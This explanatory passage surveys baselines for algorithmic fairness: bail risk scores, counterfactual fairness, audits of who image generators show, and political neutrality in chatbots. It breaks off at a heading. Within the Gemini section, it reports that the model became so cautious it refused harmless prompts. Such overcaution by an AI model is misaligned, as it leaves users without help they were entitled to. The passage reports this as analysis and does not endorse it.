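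Whether a false positive harms anyone depends on what the court does with the flag. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would never have been rearrested serve an average of 3.6 extra months, and such people in group B serve an average of 1.5. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid rearrest. In that case, a wrongly flagged person receives a service, and the group with fewer flags may have reason to complain.

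### Giving up one equality

A designer can choose which equality to give up. In the table above, PPV and the false negative rate are equal across groups. To keep PPV equal and bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's 13%, the tool would have to miss 70% of the people in group A who go on to be rearrested, instead of 30%. Chouldechova found that matching the white false positive rate in Broward County would likewise have required a false negative rate of about 70% for black defendants.

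The remaining option is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. If the tool wrongly flags 20% of the people who are not rearrested and misses 30% of those who are, in each group, then 78% of the flagged people in group A are rearrested, compared with 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice. The identity gives a rough estimate of the gap for Broward County, where the PPV for white defendants was 59%. If that figure stayed the same and the error rates were equal, the PPV for black defendants would be about 70%. Equal error rates would therefore be possible under a rule that allowed a 12-point difference in PPV, but not under one that allowed only 5 points. The drawback is that a flag would be weaker evidence against a white defendant than against a black one, so a judge who treated all flagged defendants alike would be holding white defendants to a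 stricter standard.

### The same conflict for scores

COMPAS gives a score and not just a flag, and a finer scale might seem to leave room for compromise. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered scores that state a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.4, for example, 40% have the outcome.
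- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of the people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of those who do not. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

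*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and *y* = 0.6 in both groups, *x* is 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

The proof also rules out equal average scores, since a calibrated tool's average score for each group equals that group's base rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a human judge faces the same limits as a program. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a tool can meet all three conditions even approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

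Neither exception helps much in practice. No one can come close to predicting rearrest perfectly. Equal base rates allow all three conditions, but the obvious way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that even with equal base rates, a single threshold can produce different detention and false positive rates if one group's risks are more spread out.

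The equalities are easier to satisfy together if they apply to decisions and not to scores. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who found that calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates once a person applies a threshold to them. In the example with unequal PPVs, the tool could give group A's flagged members a score of 78% and the rest 27%, and group B's flagged members 60% and the rest 14%. These are the true rearrest rates, so the scores are calibrated. A judge who detains everyone above 50% has equal error rates in both groups. The balance condition still fails, because people who are not rearrested have an average score of 37% in group A and 23% in group B. If the judge raises the threshold to 70%, the error rates also become unequal, because only members of group A go to jail.

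Other researchers let the tool pass some cases to a human. If the remaining cases have equal base rates in both groups, the tool can satisfy every condition on them. The human then has to decide the cases that made the base rates unequal.

### What the record shows

The impossibility results take recorded outcomes as given. But a court wants to know who will reoffend, and its files record only who was arrested. Chouldechova points out that American police forces cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to the figures then available. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, the recorded base rates will be misleading. Suppose 60% of defendants in both groups reoffended, and the police caught 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would then be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. This example does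 not show that both groups there reoffended at the same rate, but the records are compatible with that possibility.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) includes this gap in its definitions. It distinguishes the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the available measurements, such as a survey score. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim that a procedure is fair needs an assumption about how they relate to the measurements. The paper describes two such assumptions.

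"What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements are nearly accurate. A procedure that treats people with similar measurements similarly will then treat similar people similarly. (Yes-or-no decisions are an exception, because wherever the line falls, two nearly identical applicants can end up on opposite sides of it.)

"We're all equal" assumes that the groups have nearly the same spread of the underlying qualities, so large differences in the measurements come from the way people were measured. A college might make this assumption if it doubted that an admissions test measured ability equally well in every group. Under this assumption, equal selection rates are the right target. If it is false, they work against the better-prepared group, because its members get worse decisions than less prepared people in the other group.

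The second assumption also has a moral reading. A college could accept that the groups differ in preparation at 18 but decide not to count the difference, because it attributes it to schools that the applicants did not choose. Test scores cannot refute that position, because the disagreement is about the age from which people should answer for their own achievements. A college has to settle that question when it chooses a baseline.

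Both assumptions can also fail at once, if the groups differ somewhat but the measurements exaggerate the difference. Then neither equal selection rates nor the recorded outcomes are the right baseline, and someone has to estimate how much of the measured gap is real.

### Preserving the record or changing it

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classify fairness metrics by how they treat existing inequality. Bias-preserving metrics carry it over into the tool's decisions, while bias-transforming metrics do not use it as the starting point.

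We can apply this distinction to a hypothetical tool that reproduces the record without error. In Broward County it would flag the 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants who were rearrested. It would make no errors in either group and would be perfectly calibrated, so it would pass every test that uses the record as its baseline, but it would fail a test of equal selection rates by 12 percentage points. If the hiring company trained its tool to copy last year's decisions, a perfect copy would also pass every test that uses the record as its baseline, while repeating whatever had kept women at 20%.

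Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union non-discrimination law aims to level the playing field as well as stop new discrimination, so they recommend bias-transforming metrics. Their argument is based on EU law and would not carry over unchanged to a jurisdiction that restricts deliberate adjustment by group. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the normative assumptions often remain implicit, both in the metrics and in the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice.

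### The same person in another group

Another family of criteria compares each person with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Unlike the inaction baseline for agents, which changes the action in an otherwise identical world, this baseline changes the person's group and keeps the tool the same.

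The comparison requires a causal model, which is a set of equations showing what influences what. An analyst uses the model to infer the person's hidden characteristics from the data, then changes the person's group and recomputes everything the group affects.

In Kusner and colleagues' example of a car insurer, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. In an illustration with invented numbers, a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that group. A member with a taste of 3 has an aggressiveness of 2, so an equally aggressive imagined counterpart outside the group has a taste of 2. An insurer that charges £100 per point of taste bills the driver £300 and the counterpart £200. If it first subtracts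 1 point for members of the group, it bills both £200. The insurer therefore has to use race in its formula to treat the driver fairly.

A decision passes this test if it depends only on things that group membership does not affect. Kusner and colleagues use the test to answer the impossibility results. They argue that if race affects the recorded outcome, for example because prejudiced employers deny some borrowers the wages they need to repay a loan, the lender should predict only the part of the outcome that race did not cause. If the causal model is right, that part has the same distribution in every group, so the fairness criteria no longer conflict. In effect, replacing the outcome meets Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for equal base rates, but the criteria still conflict when measured against the original record.

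Under the same assumptions, counterfactual fairness also implies equal selection rates, because decisions that depend only on factors unrelated to race will select equal shares of each race. The reverse is not true. A company that hired the best 20% of its male applicants and a random 20% of its female applicants would have equal selection rates, but many of the women would have fared differently as men. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the claim in an earlier paper's title that the two criteria are basically the same.

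The harder problem is deciding who the imagined person is. Suppose a hiring formula deducts points for career breaks, and a woman's CV shows a three-year break. The formula passes if the baseline is the same CV with a man's name, since the score stays the same, but fails if the baseline is the person she would have been if born male, who might never have taken the break. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is often unclear what changing someone's race would mean. Changing how a decision-maker perceives race is easier to define, and researchers have done this in experiments by altering the name on a job application.

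A refinement called path-specific fairness lets the designer choose which influences to remove. An admissions committee might accept that race affects its decisions through academic preparation, but not through access to coaching for the entrance test. This choice makes the baseline more precise, and it also makes the committee responsible for saying which disadvantages count. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents the main advantage of causal models as being that designers who use them have to state assumptions that other criteria leave hidden.

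### The cost of a constraint

Fairness constraints can also make a decision worse by other standards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this effect in Broward County by comparing rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The rule that prevented the most violent crime used one risk threshold for everybody. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

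To equalise any of these rates, the court needs different thresholds for different groups. It then releases some high-risk defendants and detains the same number of lower-risk ones in their place.

| What the rule equalises between races | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
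| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In the terms used earlier, the single threshold is a form of neutral treatment because it holds everyone to the same standard, while the constraints aim at neutral effects. The table shows the losses from moving from the single threshold to the constraints in this county, with crime measured by arrests.

Nilforoshan and colleagues make the stronger claim that causal criteria usually lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other feasible policy is better according to everyone whose preferences count. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college whose staff wanted more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group, but disagreed about how much weight to give each. For every causal criterion they tested, another policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class.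 They then proved that the same holds for most of these criteria in almost every possible population.

Counterfactual fairness did worst because it required a lottery in this simulation. The criterion makes each applicant's chance of admission equal to the average chance of that applicant's possible counterparts in the other group. Race affects test scores in complicated ways, so the counterparts of the applicant with the highest chance could have any score. Their average can equal that highest chance only if they all have it. The same argument applies to everyone else, so all applicants must have an equal chance. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

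An invented example shows why a lottery is dominated. A college has 50 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. The average chance of graduating is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second, so a lottery that admits 25 people from each produces 25 graduates on average. Suppose the best-prepared quarter of applicants would graduate 90% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. Admitting them instead produces about 42 graduates with the same mix of students. Replacing one student from the first group with the next-best applicant from the second makes the class more diverse and barely lowers the expected number of graduates.

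*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the objection to non-causal criteria and adds a medical example. Suppose doctors offer a diabetes test to everyone above a certain level of risk. In a group where diabetes is more common, a larger share of healthy people will usually be above that level and take the test. To equalise testing rates among healthy people, the doctors would have to test some people with little to gain or turn away others with more to gain, which would leave the patients themselves worse off.

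Critics on the other side of the debate share part of this worry. Mittelstadt, one of Wachter's co-authors, spoke at the Hertie School about "levelling down" in fair machine learning, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off.

### Replies to the Pareto objection

In the college example, the "everyone" in "worse for everyone" does not include the applicants. A badly prepared applicant has a better chance in a lottery than under any policy that selects on test scores. The theorem covers decision-makers who care about graduation and diversity and agree on how to rank applicants within a group. It does not cover people who think a fair procedure matters in itself. Still, it is hard to see what a college lottery offers people who support counterfactual fairness because they want to help a disadvantaged group, since another policy would admit more of its members.

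The better policy may also be illegal, because the best policies in the simulation set a separate admission threshold for each race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* acknowledges that in 2023 the United States Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Where such a ban applies, the comparison should be with the best lawful policy, which may produce fewer graduates or less diversity. The ban does not justify the fairness constraints, though, because many of them also require separate thresholds.

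Another reply is that the estimated harms depend on what gets recorded. The estimated 9% rise in violent crime in Broward County is a rise in recorded arrests. If the police are more likely to catch black offenders than others, the single threshold overstates the benefit of detaining black defendants, and equal detention rates would increase violent crime by less than estimated. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about neighbourhoods, where arrests rise with the number of officers on patrol. The reply is much weaker for diabetes, because blood test results do not depend on policing. The estimates also leave out long-term effects, which can change the result in lending.

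There are some mathematical exceptions. If changing an applicant's race would move every test score by the same amount, a college can satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by using two admission thresholds that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real differences are so uniform. They also found that the least demanding causal criterion, which requires only that rejected applicants in each group would have graduated at equal rates if admitted, can sometimes be met without loss. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that the same objection applies to constraints that only have to be met approximately.

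The criteria can also be used as alarms instead of constraints. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* discusses this diagnostic role, in which a gap in error rates prompts someone to look for a cause. The impossibility results mean that at least one alarm will nearly always sound, so the people running the tool need to decide in advance which gaps they will investigate. But an alarm does not force a court to release one person and detain another, and the Pareto objection does not apply to it.

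Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and have designers pursue the outcomes they want directly. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each outcome. In their simulation, belonging to the disadvantaged group counted for as much as a 25-point higher chance of graduating. The mathematics gives no reason to choose 25 points over 10 or 40, and they concede that it is hard in practice to find out what people prefer. A college that adopts this method no longer needs a baseline, but it has to justify the number it chooses to the applicants it rejects.

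## Choosing whom an image generator shows by default

When a user types "a doctor", an image generator has to choose the details the prompt leaves out, such as the doctor's apparent sex, age and skin colour. The person in the picture does not exist, so there are no court or payroll records to check these details against. But over many pictures, the output forms a distribution that can be compared with at least six baselines.

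| Baseline for "a doctor" | What "no change" means | What someone still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The generator adds no skew of its own | Which pictures count as doctors, and who chose them |
| Profession in the user's country | Pictures match the doctors a user might meet | Which year, and whether trainees count |
| Profession worldwide | Pictures match all living doctors | How to count them where records are poor |
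| General population | Doctors resemble their patients | Which country's population, or the world's |
| Equal shares | Every group appears equally often | The list of groups |
| User's expectation | The picture matches what the user had in mind | Whether to copy a misconception |

The baseline depends a good deal on the country. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* uses a survey in which 62% of American doctors are men, while *Seeing Is Believing?* uses English health service data in which only 47% of specialty doctors are men. Part of the gap may come from counting different kinds of doctor. A generator whose doctors are 55% male shows too few men by the American baseline and too many by the English one. If it shows the same mix in both countries, it can meet both baselines only if the rule allows a tolerance of at least 7.5 percentage points,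 half the gap between them.

The date chosen for the baseline also matters. *Generative AI in Medicine* found that generated doctors partly resembled the current American workforce. But in 12 of 19 specialties, their gender mix differed significantly from that of residents (the doctors now in specialist training), usually because the images showed too few women.

Equal shares depend on how people are divided into categories. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for steering generators, aims for 20% for each of five racial classes. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) sorts faces into White, Black, Asian and Indian, so equal shares would give 25% of the pictures to white people and 50% to people of Asian or Indian appearance. Merging the last two categories would cut their combined share to a third.

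Judging pictures by what the user expects has a different weakness. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world, so a popular generator helps to create the expectations by which its later pictures would be judged.

### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

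Suppose that 60% of the doctors in an image generator's training pictures are men. If the generator draws at random in that proportion, about 60 of every 100 doctors it shows will be men. If it always shows the most likely case, all 100 will be men, and this would be true even if men made up only 51% of the doctors in the training pictures.

A developer can remove women from a generator's pictures of doctors without intending to. This can happen if 60% of real doctors are men and the developer scores each picture separately, giving it a point if its doctor has the same sex as a real doctor picked at random. A generator that always draws a man then scores 60%, while one that draws men 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Tuning for the higher score therefore produces a generator that draws only men.

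Real generators usually fall somewhere in between. One way to model this is to raise the odds to a power *k*. The odds of a man are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With *k* = 2 they become 2.25, or 69% men, and with *k* = 5 about 7.6, or 88%. Smith and colleagues call this tendency "distribution sharpening" and report a case in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data but about 10% of those in the output. Squaring the odds gives that result, since 1 to 3 becomes 1 to 9, but a mismatch between the prompt and the training captions could produce the same gap. Generators also sometimes show only one group. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) ran 100 prompts through three models, and in 31.7% of the 300 cases every picture showed a man.

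A single picture cannot match a baseline of 60% men and 40% women. A picture of a man is 40 points away from it and a picture of a woman is 60 points away, so a rule applied to one picture at a time would always favour the man. The rule has to be applied to a set of pictures, and a small set can be misleading. A generator that samples at the baseline rates will still return four men in about 13% of sets of four (0.6⁴), and a user who sees one of those sets cannot tell whether the generator is biased.

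### What the audits found

Early audits found large gaps between generated images and the American workforce. In 2024 *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* reported on 1,000 pictures from five platforms. Of these, 93% showed men and 82% showed white people, while 62% of American doctors were men and 63% were white. One platform drew no women. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi found only 8 of 43 occupations within five points of American workforce figures. That audit was unusual in setting a tolerance. Most of the work Smith and colleagues surveyed names a target and measures the distance to it without specifying how much distance is acceptable.

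Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial models on 75 prompts about people at work. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. Men appeared in 93.0% of pictures for stereotypically male jobs, 22.5% for stereotypically female jobs and 68.3% for the rest. The audit also measured how much further each model's output was from a 50/50 split than the workforce is. Three of the 13 models show how much depends on the baseline:

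| Model | Men, all jobs | Men, "male" jobs | Men, "female" jobs | Skew relative to US workforce | Skew relative to world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 46.7% | 96% | 4% | +43.8% | +42.6% |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 57.3% | 88% | 24% | +0.6% | −2.0% |
| Nova Canvas | 48.6% | 64% | 37.5% | −58.5% | −59.1% |

Gen-4 was close to equal shares across all jobs combined, but it stereotyped individual jobs more than any other model. Nova Canvas came closest to equal shares job by job, so it had the highest fairness score, but it was also furthest from the labour data. Imagen 4 Fast exaggerated the American skew and understated the global one, though with about 25 pictures per group, both differences could easily be due to chance.

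Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. Men made up 77.0% of the people drawn by the oldest version and 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% of those drawn by the later ones, so progress was neither steady nor large. Women are 48% of American scientists but were only 1–18% of the generated ones. The 48% includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%), so the size of the gap depends on which scientists are counted. The choice of baseline matters less for cleaners, because women were 8–20% of the generated cleaners, which is below their share of janitors (29%), housekeepers (89%) and a weighted average of the two (46%).

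The finding that image generators exaggerate gender gaps can disappear when the comparison uses another country's statistics. Klassert and colleagues compared 21,140 pictures from five models with German employment statistics and found no exaggeration of the real gaps, unlike earlier researchers who used American data. Their evidence is weaker than a job-by-job comparison because they had to match 151 occupations to broad sectors as best they could. The language of the prompt also mattered. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed white people in 68% of pictures for English prompts and 97% for German ones.

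Averages over several tools can also hide errors. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, examined 1,000 generated images of eye doctors. Men made up 69% of the doctors shown, compared with 71–73% of the profession. But the shares for the four tools were 54%, 57%, 79% and 84%, all further from the profession's figure than the average was. DALL-E 3 produced far more men than Midjourney in this study, but in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, which covered critical-care doctors, DALL-E 3 produced the most women and Midjourney the fewest. A tool's accuracy for one specialty may well not carry over to another.

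Newer tools still have the problem. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined 4,400 pictures of anaesthesia and intensive-care staff from four tools, including Gemini. Men made up 68.5% of the staff shown on average, and up to 90% of those in leadership roles. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 named occupations, mostly jobs where women are a large majority in the United States, such as nurse and dental hygienist.

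Two commercial models have opposite gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 with "a person" and three similar phrases, 400 times each. Women appeared in 93.7% of Gemini's pictures and men in 70.6% of GPT's. Changing "a human being" to "someone" cut GPT's share of men from 99.2% to 27.5%. Software classified over 96% of the faces as white. The prompts named no occupation, so the workforce can't serve as the baseline, but for gender, using the general population gives almost the same result as using equal shares.

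A generator could match its baseline for gender and race and still shift a trait that nobody had listed, such as attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, with prompts that didn't mention looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, human raters scored the faces as more attractive than photographs of real people. In a simulated hiring exercise, people who had seen especially attractive generated faces advanced 72.5% of real candidates to interview, while people who had seen ordinary photographs advanced 77.4% of the same candidates.

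### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. A deliberately misspelt request for a German soldier of 1943 produced images that included an Asian woman and a Black man in Nazi uniforms. Gizmodo (2024) also reported Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people. By 22 February Google had paused the feature, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

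According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, Google had added a diversity phrase to the system prompt, the text that a company attaches to every user's request. Google's own account is less specific. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) says that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had separately become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

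In terms of an impact rule, Google had chosen a baseline but had not limited the prompts it covered. Raghavan's post limits it to generic requests, which should return a range of people, while requests that specify a type of person or a historical setting should return accurate pictures. Google kept pictures of people switched off while it worked on this and promised extensive testing. Its report on a later model, *Imagen 3* (2024), describes measuring the spread of apparent age, gender and skin tone in response to generic prompts. The age measure has only two categories, up to 30 and over 30, so it would miss a complete absence of old people.

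### Whether the unprompted model is neutral

Many of Gemini's critics assumed that the proper baseline was what the model would have drawn without Google's phrase. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that this output is no more neutral, because people also chose the training data, the model's design and the raters whose judgements shaped it. If a model without the phrase draws almost only white men as doctors, that reflects a decision to train it on unrepresentative pictures, and adding the phrase may bring its output closer to the real profession. Developers routinely use system prompts to correct flaws left by training, and Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the phrase to an instruction that Databricks reportedly gave its chatbot to answer simple questions concisely.

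Hills's phrase "baseline hell" has been applied to generative AI, and the prompt "a doctor" shows why. The user, a woman who practises medicine and a patient could each claim that the picture should suit them, and none of them is obviously entitled to that.

Their argument shows that the unprompted output isn't neutral by nature, but it doesn't show that the two versions are equally far from every baseline. Suppose a generator draws 95% men without the phrase and 60% with it, while the profession is 62% male. Measured against the profession, the phrase cuts the deviation from 33 points to 2. The unprompted output is the right baseline for measuring how much the phrase changed, which is 35 points, but that measurement doesn't settle whether Google should make the change.

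### Does a narrower application help?

Grimmelmann and colleagues use a history tutor to show that a specific application can have a clear baseline. They say the tutor would fail at its job if it showed racially diverse Nazi soldiers, even to a pupil who asked for them. The baseline is clear because the tutor's purpose makes accuracy the standard.

Accuracy can rule out some pictures, but it doesn't settle which of the rest to show. Suppose that 4% of a country's doctors in 1900 were women, and a tutor illustrates each lesson on the period with one picture of a doctor. If the tutor always drew the most likely case, it would never show a woman. If it sampled at random, it would show one in about 25 lessons. A teacher might reasonably show one much sooner, to explain how women entered the profession. None of these pictures would be false, so the tutor still needs a baseline for how often to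 show the rare case.

Even a narrow subject does not always make a picture's purpose clear. Gandhi and colleagues asked for pictures of a particular kind of eye doctor in North America, and still had two standards for judging them. Pictures meant to portray the profession as it is should match the workforce, while pictures meant to make students feel that they could belong might be closer to parity. The output was 69% men, within four points of the workforce share and 19 points from parity. Knowing what a picture is for helps in choosing between these standards, but a general-purpose generator seldom has that information.

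The critics' best reply is that some prompts supply their own standard. A request for a German soldier of 1943 names a time and a place, so the records of that army are relevant whether the user is talking to a history tutor or a general chatbot. Raghavan concedes this for Gemini. Users who want fiction can say so, and accuracy is the more sensible default for those who don't. This limits the claim that general models have no baseline, but it does not support the unprompted model, which can also get history wrong, and it supplies no standard for "a doctor", which names neither a time nor a place.

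For prompts of that sort, one option is to let the user choose the distribution. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that offers equal shares, national or world statistics, or the user's own figures. A language model looks up the statistics, records its sources and writes a separate prompt for each group, and the system generates pictures from those prompts in the chosen proportions. Nizam and Davis do not claim that any of the targets is correct, and *FairGen* (2025), another method for hitting a chosen distribution, also leaves the choice to others. Someone must still set the default for users who express no preference. In most of Nizam and Davis's experiments, the default was world statistics where these existed and equal shares of six skin types otherwise. Results are harder to check when the target comes from labour statistics, which count people by race.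 Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead, because nobody can reliably read race from a face, so they can report which way the mix of pictures shifted but not whether it reached the target.

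## Choosing and testing a reference point for political answers

Asking a chatbot "Should our city charge drivers to enter the centre?" leaves as much open as asking for a picture of a doctor. The chatbot has to choose which arguments to include, how much space to give each and whether to recommend anything. Developers and researchers mostly judge such answers against five baselines: equal treatment of opposed requests, public opinion, the midpoint between parties, coverage in proportion to sources, and readers' perceptions of slant.

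### One answer and five baselines

In an invented city, 70% of residents support the charge and 30% oppose it. One of the two main parties supports it and the other opposes it. Of the arguments in newspapers and research reports, 80% favour the charge. When 55% of an answer supported the charge, readers in a survey were equally likely to see a tilt in either direction. The chatbot's answer gives 60% of its space to the case for the charge.

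| Baseline | Share of the answer for the charge at the baseline | Tilt of the actual answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 70% | −10 |
| Midpoint between the parties | 50% | +10 |
| Coverage in proportion to sources | 80% | −20 |
| Readers' perception | 55% | +5 |
| Equal treatment of opposed requests | Not defined for a single answer | Unknown |

Testing the last row requires a second request. A tester could ask for one essay in favour of the charge and another against it, then check whether the chatbot put as much work into both. Like the fairness criteria for bail and lending, this test uses the treatment of one side as the baseline for the other.

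The right baseline depends on what the chatbot is for. Public opinion is a good baseline for predicting the result of a local vote, but a bad one for answering factual questions. If 70% of residents wrongly believed that the charge would apply to bicycles, the chatbot should not agree with them 70% of the time.

### Three ways to reflect a divided public

Even a developer who chooses public opinion as the baseline has to decide how an answer should reflect it. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three possibilities:

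- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If 100 residents' worth of questions came in about the charge, it would answer yes about 70 times and no about 30 times.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. It says yes when asked to answer as a supporter and no when asked to answer as an opponent.
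- Overton pluralism: the model puts all the reasonable answers into one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.

Distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary in proportion to the views of a population, is useful for simulating a survey. It is poorly suited to giving advice, because each user gets a one-sided answer and the side is random. A model that always gave the most common answer would be no better, because a view held by 70% of people would appear in 100% of its answers. Some image generators exaggerate the majority in the same way when they depict doctors.

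A steerable model can produce the same totals in a different way. If its users have the same mix of views as the city and each asks for an answer from their own side, 70% of the answers will be yes and 30% no. The overall distribution matches public opinion, but no user hears an opposing argument.

Under Overton pluralism, everyone hears both cases, and the 70/30 split does not determine how much space each should get. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Popularity is a poor test, because a cut-off at 5% support would exclude a well-argued proposal with 3% and include a popular conspiracy theory.

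### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues list eight techniques for approximating neutrality, one of which closely resembles Overton pluralism. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems on the market.

In their definitions, *M*(*x*) is the model's answer to question *x*, and *y*₀ is the direct answer the user wants. The function dist measures how far apart two answers are in meaning, and *k* is a chosen threshold. A subscript *i* marks an answer or model with bias *i*, while *b*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are descriptions of that bias. *K* and *L* are two sets of background information, such as the home states of two users.

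| Technique | Formal condition | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *M*(*x*) = ∅ | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions creates a bias |
| Avoidance | dist(*M*(*x*), *y*₀) > *k* | A related but indirect answer can confuse the user or imply a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}, all the reasonable views | Answers are long, and weak views can gain credibility |
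| Output transparency | *M*(*x*) = {*y*ᵢ, *b*(*i*)} | A biased answer can still do harm with a label on it |
| Uniform neutrality | *M*(*x* given *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* given *L*) | The model cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user with bias *j* gets model *M*ⱼ | Users hear their own views back, and separate models take computing power |
| System transparency | *M*ᵢ comes with *B*(*i*) | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
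| Neutrality through diversity | Var(*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)) > *k* | Users face conflicting answers, and some systems may be unsafe |

It is hard for a chatbot to avoid a political question without seeming to take a side. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, the reply may seem to endorse 30%, because the current share has become the baseline without anyone choosing it.

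When users disagree, a model cannot satisfy both uniform neutrality, which requires the same answer for everybody, and reflective neutrality, which requires different answers. Many current models satisfy neither. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models' positions changed with the wording of the question and moved towards the ideology the user had stated.

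Uniform neutrality also permits a model that gives everyone the same slanted answer, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. The diversity condition similarly permits a slanted market, because it measures the spread of models' positions and ignores their balance. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a market with nine models at −1 and one at +1 has a variance of 0.36. It therefore scores higher than a balanced market with five models at −0.5 and five at +0.5, which has a variance of 0.25.

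In a small trial, Fisher and colleagues checked which techniques four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The researchers wanted direct answers about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of views in 68.8% of cases. Presenting both sides is a fault when the developer regards the matter as settled. (GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own.)

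### OpenAI's test of single answers

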